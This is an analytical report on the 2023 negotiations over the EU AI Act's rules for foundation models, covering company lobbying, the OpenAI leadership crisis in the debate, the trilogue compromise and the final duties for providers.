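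His role caused a dispute in France. Its transparency authority had barred him for three years from lobbying and from owning shares in the technology sector, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. Corporate Europe Observatory says the lobbying ban covered only his former colleagues in government, and cites reports that his Mistral shares earned him €23 million. PYMNTS reported that Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly told the government that O and Mistral had influenced its position in order to weaken the law. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, who had invited Altman to France after OpenAI dismissed him, denied that the government spoke for private interests and said it was supporting European innovation against the large technology companies.

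Critics found that defence harder to accept in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral had been negotiating the deal while it lobbied for looser rules. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. Mistral had a commercial interest that it did not make public during the debate. The overlap does not show that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying, and Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules.

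### Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha had excellent access to the German government. Corporate Europe Observatory counts twelve meetings between June and November 2023 with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Habeck and Wissing. In August, Andrulis met the entire government at a cabinet retreat. Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), the company's entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, lists only €30,001 to €40,000 in spending for 2023 and the equivalent of 0.35 full-time employees. The original entry, Bundestag (2023), includes the AI Act among the subjects of the company's lobbying.

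The campaign group LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha argued, as the German government did, that the law should regulate only the uses of AI models. In public, however, the company accepted more regulation than the non-paper offered. The statement it signed with the European AI Forum on 24 October did not oppose tiers in principle. It proposed documentation and internal red-teaming for every foundation model. For developers that did not publish their models, it added outside red-teaming, risk assessment and independent audits. The three governments proposed none of these additional duties.

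Aleph Alpha (2023) cautiously welcomed the December deal and said it had "always advocated a moderate regulatory approach". Its CEO, Andrulis, credited "a lot of work" for improvements near the end, and called earlier drafts "much worse" in MLex's *EU's AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final law was "perfectly manageable" for Mistral. In 2025 he still thought it was too focused on technology, according to Bertuzzi's *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (2025).

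The companies probably influenced the French and German governments, given their access and the similarity of their arguments. It is harder to say how much, because both governments already wanted national AI companies to succeed, and their countries' largest industry federations, BDI in Germany and MEDEF in France, also wrote to the negotiators against two-tier regulation, as Table.Media reported on 17 November. Lobbying explains Italy's position less well, because neither start-up was Italian and the evidence of their access comes from France, Germany and Brussels.

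## Who brought the OpenAI crisis into the debate, and what did they argue?

A few supporters of binding rules publicly cited Sam Altman's dismissal to support their case, including both of Parliament's lead negotiators and the Dutch minister for digitalisation. The French digital minister saw the dismissal as a chance to recruit. Most of the open letters and opinion pieces about foundation models published in the next two weeks did not mention the crisis.

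### Negotiators and ministers

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, made the most quoted statement. Reuters published it in *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023) on 21 November, when Altman still seemed to be on his way to Microsoft. Benifei said the drama showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". He wanted regulation to be "sound, transparent and enforceable", especially for the most powerful models. He had been defending Parliament's binding rules since June, so the crisis gave him a new argument for a position he already held.

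Dragoş Tudorache, the other lead negotiator, was more careful. In France 24's *AI requires broad 'oversight, safeguards because of impact and versatility they have'*, a live interview from around 20 November, he declined to guess why the board had acted, but he still drew the lesson for Europe that "we need safeguards for these models because of the impact they have". He added that the models were versatile and would soon be inside many products. These reasons did not depend on Altman's firing, and Tudorache had held the same view for some time. In *Le Monde* of 24 October, Piquard (2023) quoted him as saying that voluntary commitments were not enough, as social networks had shown.

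Tudorache did not use the crisis to harden his position. When the presenter asked about the French, German and Italian paper, he said Parliament was negotiating with the Spanish presidency and that everyone would have to "give a little and take a little".

Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister, told Reuters that "the lack of transparency and the dependence on a few influential companies" underlined the need for regulation. Her remark stands out because her government had a vote in the Council, where the dispute over foundation models had started. But she did not mention foundation models or the three governments' plan in the words Reuters quoted. It is also unclear what she had argued before the crisis, so her remark does not show that the crisis changed her mind.

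Jean-Noël Barrot had reacted sooner. On Saturday 18 November, the day after the dismissal, he posted on X that "Sam Altman, his team and their talents are welcome in France" (De Clercq, 2023, *Ousted OpenAI CEO Altman welcome in France, minister says*). He did not mention the AI Act, although France, Germany and Italy circulated their proposal for codes of conduct the same day. His offer fitted the industrial policy that President Macron had described the day before in a video message to technology leaders. Macron said that generative AI had huge potential and that France had to make sure the technology learned from more than English-language content. He also promised adequate regulation and welcomed Kyutai, a new French non-profit AI laboratory with nearly €300 million.

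Several other people at the centre of the talks seem to have said nothing in public about OpenAI. The think tank CEPA quoted Carme Artigas, the Spanish presidency's negotiator, as insisting that Europe "cannot turn away from foundation models", but she does not appear to have commented publicly on the dismissal. She had to find a text that both Parliament and the three governments could accept, which may have been a good reason to avoid the subject.

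Thierry Breton's silence on the crisis is more surprising. Rappler reported that in May, when Altman warned that OpenAI might leave Europe, Breton replied that the EU's rules protected its citizens and "this cannot be bargained". In late November he attacked the companies' lobbying, saying that "Big Tech and AI startup Mistral do not represent the public interest", according to Open Future. He could easily have cited the crisis to support this, but there is no known remark by him about it.

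Chancellor Scholz and more than 1,000 experts attended the German government's digital summit in Jena on 20 and 21 November, during the OpenAI crisis, according to the economics ministry (BMWK, 2023). Ministers Robert Habeck and Volker Wissing spoke firmly against restricting the basic technology, while civil society representatives called for strict rules, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Controversy at digital summit on AI*. Aussiedlerbote also reported that Habeck warned against over-regulation in a podcast by the digital association Bitkom. Neither minister is known to have commented on OpenAI.

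Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said of the AI Act that "it could turn out in a way that is existential for us", but Eulerpool's *Critical Two Weeks*, which quotes him, does not connect his warning with OpenAI. The Reuters article includes no reaction from an Italian minister or from Mistral, though they may have commented elsewhere.

### Commentators

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the large AI companies, made the most direct appeal. In an open letter to European leaders on 20 November, Marcus (2023) predicted that the events at OpenAI would lead to "considerable, unpredictable instability". He wrote that Europe could not rely purely on companies to regulate AI when "their own internal governance can be deeply conflicted", and asked the leaders not to "gut" the AI Act. In a later post on X, he wrote that "we can't trust big tech to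 self-regulate".

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who worked on technology policy at Stanford University, thought the dispute at OpenAI was at least partly about how future models would affect society. In GZERO Media's *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat*, she argued that companies should not settle this question among themselves, because deciding which risks are acceptable requires public research and scrutiny. She hoped the "soap opera" at OpenAI would show the need for "democratic governance, not corporate governance".

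The interviewer then asked what she would do if she were still in Parliament. Schaake said she would have worked on regulation before, during and after the crisis: "I would not have changed my activities because of it." She called the crisis an alarm bell in her next reply, but for her it confirmed the case for regulation without adding to it.

On 21 November, *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023), published by the London institute Chatham House, argued that "a tiny cadre of technology leaders, billion-dollar companies and venture capitalists" controlled AI while public oversight lagged behind. The institute disclosed that OpenAI had supported its three-month project on democratising AI. The article calls for oversight in general terms, but it never names the AI Act and says little about how the EU should treat foundation models.

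The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, connected the crisis to the AI Act in *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, which appeared after Altman's return. It argued that unstable leadership could make a company neglect safety as it hurried to keep its competitive edge, and that the Act should therefore cover foundation models. This is possible, but instability can also slow a company down. OpenAI's staff, for example, spent several days during the crisis deciding whether to resign.

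Two other commentators were more interested in how the crisis would affect the negotiations. Bill Echikson of CEPA wrote that it "might yet derail" the three governments' effort to keep the models behind ChatGPT out of the law, though he also thought Europe and the United States might end up agreeing on voluntary codes. An article by VentureBeat, a technology news site, which survives on AIPressRoom as *Why does the EU AI Act hang in the balance?*, described the OpenAI and AI Act disputes as conflicts between people who wanted to make money from AI or keep innovation open and people who feared that AI might destroy humanity.

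Fewer people made the connection than the amount of coverage suggests. CEPA and VentureBeat both reused Benifei's quotation from Reuters. Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate* reused it too, along with quotations from van Huffelen and Marcus. Silicon UK wrote that the dismissal had brought "a renewed sense of urgency" to the talks, but its evidence was those three quotations.

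### The open letters and opinion pieces

Campaigners published a great deal in the last week of November, when the OpenAI crisis was still fresh. Most of them left it out, including these supporters of binding rules:

- On 26 November, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and a group of academics and policy specialists wrote to Macron, Meloni and Scholz. In AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), they warned that companies might put profits before safety and that nobody knew who would monitor the codes. They also thought that codes would reward companies that neglected them at the expense of those that complied.
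- On 27 November, fourteen AI specialists published an article in *Le Monde*. Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023), in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position*, and their co-signatories argued that a voluntary code might never take effect properly. They expected binding rules to help European developers, because compliance would work as a label of trust.
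- On 28 November, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Schaake, Marcus and others appealed to the German government. They argued that only the developer of a foundation model knows its training data and safeguards well enough to deal with its risks.
- A few days earlier, several of the same people had signed a more general letter in favour of the tiered approach. They estimated that the duties for high-impact models would affect fewer than 20 organisations in the world, each with more than $100 million in capital.

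In *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*, Marcus quoted long passages from the last two letters. Neither those passages nor his own text mentions the crisis, although eight days earlier he had written to European leaders only about that.

Other supporters of regulation also made their case without citing the OpenAI crisis. Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) argued that model cards were already common and that developers filled them in without an outside check. The campaign group's newsletter, *Save the EU AI Act*, collected polls, articles and statements in favour of the rules, but nothing about Altman. The only related item Open Future mentioned was a research paper that a former OpenAI director had helped to write. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), published on 5 December, concentrated on lobbying. Meyer described the Act's difficulties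 in a Fortune newsletter on 27 November and linked to articles about OpenAI further down, but did not connect the two.

Industry had less reason to bring up the crisis, and neither of two industry statements from late November mentions OpenAI. On 27 November six technology associations, including DOT Europe, objected that labels such as "high impact" had no clear link to risk and that negotiators were adding copyright rules without assessing their effects. On 30 November the German AI Association (2023), which represented more than 400 businesses, sided with the three governments against a special tier for the most capable models.

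One clear exception is *Why Europe Must Not Let AI Firms Put Profits Before People* (Kaljulaid, 2023). Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, opened her article of 28 November with the "soap opera-like ousting" of Altman and a joke about how hard it was to align even a few board members. But she based her case for binding rules instead on the harm that social media had done to young women and girls, and on the thousands of small companies that would have to answer for faults in models they could not change.

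The letter writers may have avoided the crisis because nobody outside OpenAI knew what had caused it, and a new disclosure could have embarrassed anyone who relied on a particular explanation. They also had arguments that bore more directly on the Act's text. One important disagreement was about where developers can reduce risk, which an account of who had won at OpenAI would not have helped to settle. According to Eulerpool, Aleph Alpha and other developers held that safety filters could only work at the level of the application. The signatories of the letter to the German government believed nearly the opposite. A company that builds an application can filter what users see, but it can't change what the model learned in training.

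### Do promises survive a change of leadership?

Benifei and Marcus both argued that a company's promises are only as reliable as the people who run it. The events of that week partly support them. OpenAI had three chief executives in five days, and Chatham House noted that one of them, Emmett Shear, had spoken about slowing the development of AI. A voluntary promise about how carefully to release new models could have meant something different under each chief executive.

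There was no evidence that OpenAI had dropped a safety commitment during the crisis. Twitter was a better example of a company dropping a voluntary commitment after a change in control. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, and the next year it left the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that the Commission could not prevent this. An expert at a Science Media Center (2023) press briefing on 7 December also cited Twitter, and said that an owner who no longer likes a code simply leaves it.

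Only Chatham House came close to making a more interesting argument, based on OpenAI's structure. The nonprofit board's power to dismiss the chief executive was legally binding inside the company, which made it a stronger form of self-regulation than a code of conduct without sanctions, and it still failed. The episode is not evidence that the board was right about a danger, because the directors never said what the danger was. Schaake also feared that people would draw the wrong lesson and give up on limiting the power of investors.

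An obvious objection to these arguments is that the AI Act would not have prevented any part of the crisis. The rules that Parliament and Spain had proposed concerned models. They did not decide who could sit on OpenAI's board, when the board could dismiss someone, or whether Microsoft could hire the staff.

Benifei could reply that this was his point, since a legal duty to test a model binds the company that provides it even when the chief executive changes. It is harder to say whether the codes in the French, German and Italian paper would have done the same. That depends on whether "mandatory self-regulation" meant compulsory model cards for every developer or a code that bound only its signatories. The table shows how both readings, and the Spanish drafts of early November, would apply to decisions that a new leadership might take.

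| Decision | Spanish drafts | Compulsory model cards | Code for signatories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop documenting a model | Illegal; the Commission could impose sanctions | Illegal, but without a fine at first | Possible after leaving the code |
| Stop red-teaming a very capable model | Illegal; the Commission could impose sanctions | Probably legal, since red-teaming was only a suggested entry on the card | Possible after leaving the code |
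| Move the team to another company | The new company has the same duties for any comparable model it releases | The new company must publish a card | The new company must first decide to sign |

The last row was a real possibility on 20 November, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees were threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft.

Benifei's argument is strong against a code that companies can leave, but weaker against compulsory model cards, which would also have survived a change of leadership. He did not address that version of the plan, but Floridi and his co-signatories did. They called codes of conduct insufficient "even when mandatory" because it was unclear who would supervise them and how, an objection that applies whether or not a company changes its chief executive.

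Binding law also depends to some extent on a company's leaders, who can break it and accept the penalty, or withdraw a product from Europe. But either choice would require them to give something up, while leaving a voluntary code might bring them only some bad publicity.

### Can outsiders see what is happening?

Van Huffelen complained of a lack of transparency, and Schaake and Tudorache asked for more scrutiny and accountability. In the week of the crisis, the most obvious secret was why the board had dismissed Altman, and none of the drafts would have forced the directors to explain. Negotiators were discussing documentation of matters such as a model's abilities, limits and training content.

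The two kinds of secrecy are related, though. Schaake said that if the board had concerns about OpenAI's new models, it should speak out. Under the Spanish draft of 7 November, the Commission could have demanded access to a model and examined it, so the public would have depended less on the directors to speak out. The three governments' paper gave its supervisory body no such power, so if a company left a danger off its model card, the body might never have found out.

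This makes transparency a fairly good but limited argument for the Spanish drafts over the non-paper. An official with access to GPT-4 could have learned whether the model gave dangerous answers, but not whether Altman had been candid with his board. Helen Toner's allegations about safety processes would have strengthened the case for outside testing, but she didn't make them until May 2024.

### Does Europe depend on too few companies?

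Van Huffelen was also concerned about dependence on "a few influential companies". European businesses that had built products on GPT-4 faced this risk on the weekend of 18 November, when OpenAI might have lost almost all its staff within days. But the proposed rules would not have kept the service running, since a company can document and test a model properly and still stop offering it.

Both sides could use dependence as an argument. The three governments wanted light rules so that Europe could develop its own alternatives to OpenAI. Cédric O, the former French minister who advised Mistral, wrote that regulating foundation models could be "the final nail in the coffin for European technological sovereignty", as The Innovator's *The EU AI Act's Endgame* reported. Kaljulaid answered this kind of argument by saying that a tiered approach left room for new competitors, because the strictest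 duties would fall on the largest developers. The crisis made the dependence easier to see, but it didn't show whether regulation would reduce or increase it.

The German AI Association opposed the tiered approach but made a more useful point. It explained that a company using a foundation model for a high-risk purpose takes on a legal risk it cannot manage unless it has good documentation. Without documentation, such companies may prefer developers rich enough to promise to cover their customers' legal costs, and these are likely to be the same few companies that worried van Huffelen. The association therefore supported some duties for model developers towards their customers. On this narrower question, the fear of dependence does favour binding rules, because a small customer can rarely force a large supplier to hand over information.

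### Could Europe attract the talent?

With his invitation, Barrot was the only politician to treat the crisis as an opportunity for Europe. His government was asking for lighter rules on the same day, so others could easily have concluded that such rules would attract Altman's team, though he did not say so.

The conclusion would have been doubtful, because the AI Act was to cover companies that sold AI in the EU wherever they were based. A team that moved from San Francisco to Paris would have had much the same duties for its European customers as before, and any relief for developers in Paris would also have helped their rivals in California. Kaljulaid similarly pointed out that Estonia had a lively start-up scene under exactly the same EU rules as Germany.

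Money and computing power probably mattered more. Microsoft had invested about $10 billion in OpenAI and could offer jobs to everyone who wanted to leave. Kyutai, the laboratory Macron had just praised, had a total budget of about 3 percent of Microsoft's investment.

### Did OpenAI's board share the regulators' fears?

Echikson imagined that negotiators might tell the three governments, "Look, even the Open AI board shares our fears." But the directors had accused Altman only of a lack of candour, and Shear had denied that they dismissed him over a specific disagreement about safety. The argument would have been effective if they had dismissed him because they thought OpenAI's models were dangerous. There is no sign that any negotiator used it in public. Tudorache had the chance to do so on France 24, but he refused to speculate about the board's motives.

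VentureBeat's comparison has the same weakness, and it also misdescribes the supporters of the AI Act. Some of them did fear catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute campaigned on extreme risks, and Hinton and Bengio had warned about them. But on 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, listed a much wider group that wanted requirements for these models, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, Open Future and organisations from the creative sector. Meyer reported that the creative sector mainly wanted to know what developers had used as training data. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, with 45,000 member businesses, did not want small companies to carry the burden for faults in large companies' models.

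Tudorache does not fit the comparison either. He told *Le Monde* in October that large companies had an interest in talking about distant, existential risks because it distracted from more immediate problems. When France 24 asked him how worried people should be if the law failed, he talked about discrimination by AI systems in banks, insurance companies, schools and hospitals.

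## How was the deadlock broken?

The deadlock ended in stages between 19 November and 7 December 2023. The Commission offered codes of practice to win over France, Germany and Italy. Parliament accepted codes on condition that legal duties backed them. Spain then combined the codes and duties in one text, which the negotiators made somewhat stricter during the first night of the final trilogue.

### The Commission's offer of 19 November

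The Commission sent out its compromise on a Sunday, one day after the three governments circulated their non-paper and two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The compromise kept Spain's two tiers but weakened the duties.

According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023), the Commission's new text dropped the term "foundation model" and referred instead to general-purpose AI models. It treated these separately from general-purpose AI systems, as the three governments had asked. The Commission also adopted their idea of a model card for every model.

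Accounts differ on the upper tier, which covered models that posed a systemic risk. Taylor Wessing (2023) described additional monitoring obligations for these models, and codes giving companies practical guidance on compliance. Digital Watch described a non-binding code for the riskiest models. The law would probably have named some duties and left most of their content to the codes. Taylor Wessing noted that the text did not mention sanctions.

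The Commission had moved a long way towards the three governments on how the rules would work, but it still thought the most powerful models needed special treatment, which was the part of Spain's plan that the non-paper explicitly opposed.

Representatives of all three institutions discussed the text on 21 November. They did not agree on it, but it became the new basis for the talks. Two days later the governments' experts met again to look for a common position, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*.

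### Parliament's conditions

Parliament's negotiators replied in a working document on 24 November. DLA Piper reports that they could accept codes of practice only alongside transparency duties for all models. They also wanted small companies, civil society and academics to write the codes.

On Monday 27 November the two sides held another technical meeting. Parliament's side set out what it wanted alongside a code, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* describes:

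- Developers would have to give the companies that built on their models enough technical information to comply with the Act.
- Models with systemic risks would face binding rules on cybersecurity, on evaluation and testing, and on environmental impact.
- The future AI Office might examine a developer's documentation and evaluate the model itself.

In return, Parliament offered to let the criteria for sorting models change as the technology developed, and to let the law exempt models used in fundamental research.

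The presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, and the meeting ended without progress on foundation models.

### Spain's note of 28 November

The next day, the Spanish presidency asked the ambassadors for a new mandate in document 16097/23. The attached draft articles went beyond codes of practice and imposed legal duties on every developer of a general-purpose AI model. Following a code would be one way to show compliance.

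Spain could not promise Parliament anything on Monday that the other governments had not yet authorised, and a negotiator has little reason to reveal a concession before getting permission to make it. The apparent reversal within 24 hours was therefore probably not a real change of position.

Spain told the ambassadors that the Council had wanted rules for systems and Parliament had wanted rules for models, but that both approaches seemed to come from "the same concerns and objectives". Officials had therefore merged them in the draft, taking account of the governments' latest comments. Spain also assured the ambassadors that the draft contained "only very limited obligations", though it had an incentive to make the duties sound light because it was trying to persuade sceptical governments.

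These duties were lighter than in Spain's own drafts of early November. Developers of the riskiest models would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattacks and help the Commission get codes written. They would no longer have to red-team their models, but if they did, they would have to describe it in the documentation. The independent audits that Spain had proposed in October were also dropped.

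However, the duties for all developers went beyond a model card. They largely matched those in Spain's October plan, and developers would also have to make AI-generated content detectable by machine.

A model could enter the upper tier in two main ways. The law would presume that it had "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^26 operations, and that it had a significant impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Meeting either threshold was enough, although a developer could argue that its model was an exception. Few models, if any, had used that much computation by late 2023, but a popular American model could have qualified through its business users in the EU alone.

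The Council of the European Union document also shows where Spain expected to give way. Besides the open-source exemption, Spain asked the governments whether codes for the riskiest models could cover energy consumption, which Parliament had raised the day before. Governments preferred that the Commission update the rules later through implementing acts, which give them more say, while Parliament preferred delegated acts, which it can veto. Spain meant to insist on implementing acts but told the ambassadors that it would have to consider "some concessions" to reach a deal, and asked which cases they could give up.

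### The ambassadors' discussion of 1 December

France, Germany and Italy still did not support Spain's approach on the eve of the ambassadors' meeting, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The member states nevertheless approved the presidency's revised mandate on 1 December.

The three governments had probably let Spain negotiate about legal duties for models without accepting those duties themselves, though this can't be confirmed because ambassadors meet in private. On the day the trilogue opened, Eunews still called generative models the real hurdle because of the three governments' opposition. Their approval of the mandate nevertheless allowed Spain to offer Parliament more than a code.

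### Who could afford to wait?

By then the negotiators were working against a deadline. Spain's presidency would end on 31 December, Belgium would take over, and EU citizens would elect a new Parliament in June 2024. If the talks failed, Belgium would have only a few weeks to finish a very long law before members left to campaign. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023) put the likely delay at a year or more. Charlie Hawes of the law firm Bristows pointed out that, after such a delay, negotiators would face a Hungarian presidency, new commissioners and a Parliament with a different political make-up.

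Parliament's team had the most to lose from the deadlock. Dragoş Tudorache said in mid-November that the team regarded 6 December as "the last date" and had reserved the whole day and night. Brando Benifei wanted Europe to have its own rules to show after the American executive order on AI, the British safety summit and the G7 code of conduct. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, gave the Act at most a 10 percent chance after the failed meeting of 10 November. Five days later he put it at about 50 percent, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

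Spain also needed a deal by the end of December, because Belgium would take over the Council presidency in January and get the credit for a later one. The presidency's negotiator, Carme Artigas, told reporters on 5 December that negotiators had agreed on about 85 percent of the technical wording (The Christian Science Monitor's *EU leaders in a race against time*). The institutions risked losing that work if they started again.

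France, Germany and Italy, the three sceptical governments, could wait longer than Parliament, because without the Act developers of foundation models would have had no special duties in the EU. But they had no strong reason to let the law fail. They had supported the Act as a whole in their non-paper, and a government that blocked it over one chapter would have had to explain this to companies and citizens who wanted the rest.

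### The first 22 hours

The trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December and paused at 1 p.m. the next day. The negotiators discussed foundation models and the AI Office first. They reached a provisional deal on the models in the early hours of Thursday, a source told Reuters (Malay Mail, 2023). After 17 hours of talks, they had still not discussed police use of biometric technology.

According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out*, the outcome was close to the Commission's compromise of 19 November because it combined two tiers with codes. It was stricter in several ways than Spain's note of 28 November, though. The table compares that note with the text of 7 December, which journalists obtained and Kutterer used for her analysis.

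| Point | Spain's note, 28 November | Provisional deal, 7 December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the upper tier | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | Stricter |
| 10,000 business users | Enough by itself to presume a significant market impact | One of several criteria for the AI Office to weigh | Looser |
| Adversarial testing of the riskiest models | Developers describe any they do | Required | Stricter |
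| Energy consumption | Possible subject for codes | Developers must report it | Stricter |
| Open-source models | Question to the governments | Exempt from most duties unless they pose a systemic risk | Looser |
| Updating the thresholds | Implementing acts | Delegated acts | More power for Parliament |
| Codes of practice | A way to show compliance | A way to show compliance until formal standards exist | Little change |

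On 27 November, Parliament had asked for testing and for rules on environmental impact, and it got both. It also got its way on delegated acts, where Spain had already warned the governments to expect losses. Accounts differ on which models are subject to energy reporting. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), relying on Euractiv, applies this duty to all models, while Agence Europe limits it to the upper tier.

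It is less clear who pushed for the lower compute threshold. Kutterer reports only that negotiators considered a wide range of values. TechCrunch, in an article preserved on AIPressRoom as *EU 'final' talks to fix AI rules to run into second day*, thought that very few existing models would reach 10^25 operations and took this as a sign that lobbying by the French developer Mistral had softened the rules. The threshold is poor evidence of that, because a week earlier Spain had proposed one ten times higher, which would have covered fewer models. The open-source exemption is more likely to reflect Mistral's lobbying, since the company gave away the parameters of its first model. But TechCrunch's source thought the law might still apply to Mistral, depending on how lawyers interpreted the wording on putting a model on the market.

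Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach had prevailed over the three governments' pressure. This is fair on the main question, because the codes would now help developers comply with legal duties rather than replace them. But in October Parliament had already given up uniform duties for all models, and the new deal was much closer to Spain's tiered approach than to the text Parliament had adopted in June.

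### What else the negotiators were trading

The deal on models was provisional because a trilogue has to settle the whole law. The hardest remaining subject was *remote biometric identification*, which uses cameras and software to recognise people at a distance, usually by their faces. Parliament wanted to ban it in public places, but the governments wanted the police to be able to use it. The governments, led by France, also wanted to exempt military and defence systems from the law, including those of private contractors.

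Spain had prepared the subjects of law enforcement and foundation models together. It sent the ambassadors its law enforcement proposals on 24 November and left foundation models for 1 December, according to IAPP's *European Council presidency circulates AI Act compromise text for law enforcement* (2023). Tudorache had called foundation models, biometric identification and the division of enforcement between Brussels and the member states "interlinked", and said the institutions would have to solve them in parallel.

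By Thursday afternoon the negotiators were too tired to go on. One participant told Reuters that they needed to sleep before they could reassess the texts. During the session the Council had mistakenly announced an agreement on its website and then removed the announcement. Meanwhile, governments were pressing members of Parliament to accept a policing package very close to the Council's position. Daniel Leufer of Access Now called the package "an absolute disgrace" and urged Parliament to refuse it.

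The talks resumed at nine on Friday morning and ended shortly before midnight, after about 37 hours in all. This time the governments got more of what they wanted. With prior authorisation, police could use real-time biometric identification to prevent terrorist attacks and to find victims or suspects of listed serious crimes. In an emergency, they could also use a high-risk tool that had not yet passed its official assessment. Military and defence systems remained exempt from the law. Parliament won bans on indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or surveillance cameras, on emotion recognition at work and in schools, and on social scoring.

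CEPA's *Landmark AI deal* describes a trade in which Parliament accepted the defence exemption and police use of biometrics in return for other bans. The trade it describes did not include the rules on models, and no participant is known to have said that the governments gave way on those rules to get what they wanted on security.

The order of the talks may still have helped the governments. By Friday, Parliament had a deal on models that it would lose if the talks collapsed. The governments had less to fear from a collapse over policing, because without the Act there would be no new EU ban on police use of facial recognition. They were also more united on policing. The presidency and most governments wanted roughly the same thing, while on foundation models three governments were resisting a plan that their own presidency had written. That difference explains the uneven result at least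 as well as a secret exchange does.

### France's resistance after the deal

The French, German and Italian governments received the agreement coldly. On 11 December, three days after the talks ended, President Macron warned that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented. He complained that Britain would not have such rules for foundation models and that Europe was already far behind the United States and China.

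But the three governments had little room left to change the law. Officials spent more than a month finishing the wording, and Bertuzzi (2024) reported that governments informally tried to influence the recitals during that time. The articles were closed to changes. When Belgium took over the presidency in January, it refused significant changes because they might have broken the agreement with Parliament. It presented the final text on 24 January, and governments could only accept or reject it. Most still had reservations because they had not had time to read it properly.

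France tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and looked for enough allies to win concessions or reject the text. Its chances depended largely on Germany. The German digital minister, Volker Wissing, opposed the deal, but his coalition partners did not, and he dropped his reservations in the last week of January. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and was chairing the G7, which had AI on its agenda, so it chose not to obstruct the deal. Without Germany or Italy, France had about 15 percent of the EU's population and would have needed at least three other states with roughly 20 percent between them to block the law.

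The French government was also divided. The economy ministry disliked the rules on models, but the culture ministry wanted the protection they gave copyright holders, and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for the police. This is the clearest evidence that the bargain on security helped the rules on models survive, but it had this effect inside the French government, nearly two months after the trilogue.

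On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors approved the text unanimously. France agreed "with strict conditions", all of which concerned how the EU would apply the law:

- The rules should not hamper the development of competitive AI models.
- Transparency should not come at the expense of trade secrets.
- The duties for high-risk systems should not overburden companies.
- The EU should reassess the threshold and criteria for models with systemic risk.

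The conditions did not change the text, and Bertuzzi reports no conditions from Germany. Austria and Slovakia put formal statements on the record, and Austria's was mainly about data protection and police use of biometrics. *EU countries reach agreement on AI* (Briganti, 2024) reports that Italy's undersecretary for innovation, Alessio Butti, praised his country's "decisive contribution" to the agreement. Briganti judged that France still had doubts and had postponed them to the implementation phase.

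France had practical reasons to accept that postponement. The Commission still had to issue about 20 pieces of secondary legislation, and it planned to staff the AI Office partly with experts lent by national governments. The Commission could also change the compute threshold without reopening the law, so France could keep pressing for its fourth condition after the vote.

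## What did the final law require, and how much of the codes idea survived?

The AI Act, signed on 13 June 2024, imposes legal duties on everyone who sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. Codes survived as an optional way for providers to prove compliance. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

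### Duties for every model

The European Commission's *Article 53*, from its online edition of the Act, requires every provider to:

- document the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give the documents to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
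- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from AI training;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

The first two duties resemble the model card that France, Germany and Italy had proposed. But the three governments wanted developers' own best practices to guide the contents, whereas the Act's annexes list the minimum contents. These include energy consumption for models in both tiers.

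Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. The exemption makes some sense because outsiders can test a published model themselves. But they can't work out from the parameters what data the developer used, and the developer still has to publish the training summary and respect copyright.

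Companies outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before selling a model there. Under Article 54, the representative checks the documentation and keeps a copy for ten years. If it has reason to think the company is breaching its duties, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a business that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider, and so takes on these duties, only in exceptional cases. This protects many of the small companies that critics of the codes worried about in 2023.

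### Added duties for models with systemic risk

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can enter the stricter tier in two ways. It qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also decide that a model below that threshold is equally capable or has an equivalent impact. The criteria for this decision include the number of users and the model's access to tools.

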